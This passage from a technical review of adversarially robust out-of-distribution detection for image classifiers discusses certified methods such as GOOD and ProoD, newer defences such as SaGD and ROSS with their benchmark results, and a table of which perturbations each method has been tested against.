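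The guarantee is much more useful when the outliers are clearly different from the normal data. On SVHN at a radius of 0.03, the network with $q = 1$ had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3% on all four outlier collections in the main results, and its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. But with handwritten letters as outliers for MNIST, the guaranteed AUROC was 3.3% and the AUROC under attack was 53.8%, a range too wide to show much about the detector's real robustness.

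A certificate also applies only to the set of changes used to compute it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the guarantees extended surprisingly well to somewhat larger radii, but geometric and colour changes greatly weakened GOOD in tests by Yoon and colleagues. Changing the norm is also difficult. The method of Meinke and Hein certifies low confidence within ellipsoids around noise, but containing the ℓ∞ ball required an ellipsoid so large that the certificate became useless, even for uniform noise.

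### Later certificates

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein followed GOOD with ProoD, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). It leaves the classifier alone and certifies a separate, smaller network that estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an input is normal. The final class probabilities are

$$p_k(x) = d(x)\, c_k(x) + \left(1 - d(x)\right)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the probability from an ordinary classifier. Since $c_k$ is at most 1, an upper bound on $d$ is enough to bound the confidence. With ten classes and a guarantee that $d$ stays at or below 0.1, the confidence can't exceed $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, whatever the classifier does. The classifier can therefore have any architecture, and it needs no interval bounds of its own. Its design also addresses the overconfidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU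 networks.

Certificates can also come from the architecture. Béthune and colleagues (2023) used networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, measured by ℓ2 distance, to detect inputs outside a single normal class. If such a network scores an outlier 0.5 below the acceptance threshold, no change smaller than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance can get it accepted.

### Two newer defences and their tests

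The sharpness-aware geometric defence (SaGD) of Li and colleagues (2025) needs no outliers in training. It maps images into two curved feature spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and learns to group images of the same class together. An input's score is the distance from its features to those of a nearby training image. SaGD trains on normal images attacked with Jitter, which adds random noise to the attack's objective. The optimisation also favours network weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, since adversarial training otherwise tends to converge badly.

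Li and colleagues tested SaGD at 8/255 with five attacks, including PGD, and averaged the results with those on unaltered images. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 79.1 | 56.1 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| ATD | 87.4 | 42.6 | 77.4 | 67.6 |
| SaGD | 94.8 | 27.7 | 87.6 | 49.9 |

They also report that ACET wasn't resilient, with average FPRs above 60% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100.

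The attacks were probably too weak for these results to be compared with HALO's, which look far worse. The attacks come from a toolbox for attacking classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't say that they adapted them to target the detection score. On CIFAR-100, PGD raised SaGD's AUROC from 87.3% to 88.1%, which suggests that it was targeting something else, because an attack on the score could have done better by leaving the images unchanged. ATOM's AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 72.6% here, compared with 6.7% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its detection score at the same radius. Li and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks that left SaGD at 93.0%, but it was designed for classifiers too.

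SaGD's results also depend on the attack used in training. When PGD replaced Jitter, the average FPR on CIFAR-10 rose from 27.7% to 78.7%. It was 86.6% even on unaltered images, so that training run seems to have failed altogether.

ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, requires no training at all. Let $m$ be the median score of its 25 noisy copies of an input, and let $s$ be the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from $m$. Stoica and colleagues expect $s$ to be larger for outliers, because the network behaves less predictably there. The final score is

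$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right),$$

where $t$ is the value of $m$ that 95% of normal validation images exceed and $\lambda$ is 0.05. With $t = 0.7$ and $m = 0.9$, a stable input with $s = 0.02$ scores 1.4 and an unstable one with $s = 0.1$ scores 1.0. An input with $m = 0.6$ scores 0.6 in either case.

$S$ exceeds $t$ exactly when the median $m$ does, so a detector with its threshold at $t$ accepts the same inputs as one that uses the median alone. The stability bonus only changes the order of inputs above $t$, so it can improve the AUROC or the error at a stricter threshold, but it adds no protection at $t$.

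At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 59.1% under attacks that lower the scores of normal images and 58.8% under attacks that raise the scores of outliers. The underlying detector had 35.5% and 17.9%. On CIFAR-100, no version reached 45% in either direction. The amount of noise sets a trade-off with ordinary performance. For the version based on GEN, the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

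| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, by averaging gradients over random noise. This did less damage than the attacks on the underlying score, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They used five noisy copies at 4/255, so it is still unclear how ROSS would hold up against a thorough attack of this kind at 8/255. ROSS's own 25 copies fit in a single batch on a graphics card, and the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. The small delay makes ROSS practical for a developer who can't retrain a network, though Stoica and colleagues suggest adversarial training to defend against stronger attacks.

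### Which changes each method covers

In the table, "in training" means the method trains on that kind of attack, and "untested" means no study discussed here reports testing the method against it. The first two results columns cover attacks within a small norm ball, which is ℓ2 for RATIO and ℓ∞ for the other methods.

| Method | Small ball, outliers | Small ball, normal inputs | Corrupted outliers | Geometric and colour changes | Generated outliers |
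|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | In training | Tested, weak | Tested, mixed | Tested, mixed | Tested, weak |
| ATOM | In training | Tested, fails | Tested, mixed | Tested, fairly good | Tested, weak |
| ALOE, RATIO | In training | In training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ATD | In training | In training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| HALO | In training | In training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
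| GOOD | Certified | Untested | Untested | Tested, weak | Tested, weak |
| SaGD | Tested, doubtful attack | In training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ROSS | Tested, moderate | Tested, moderate | Untested | Untested | Untested |
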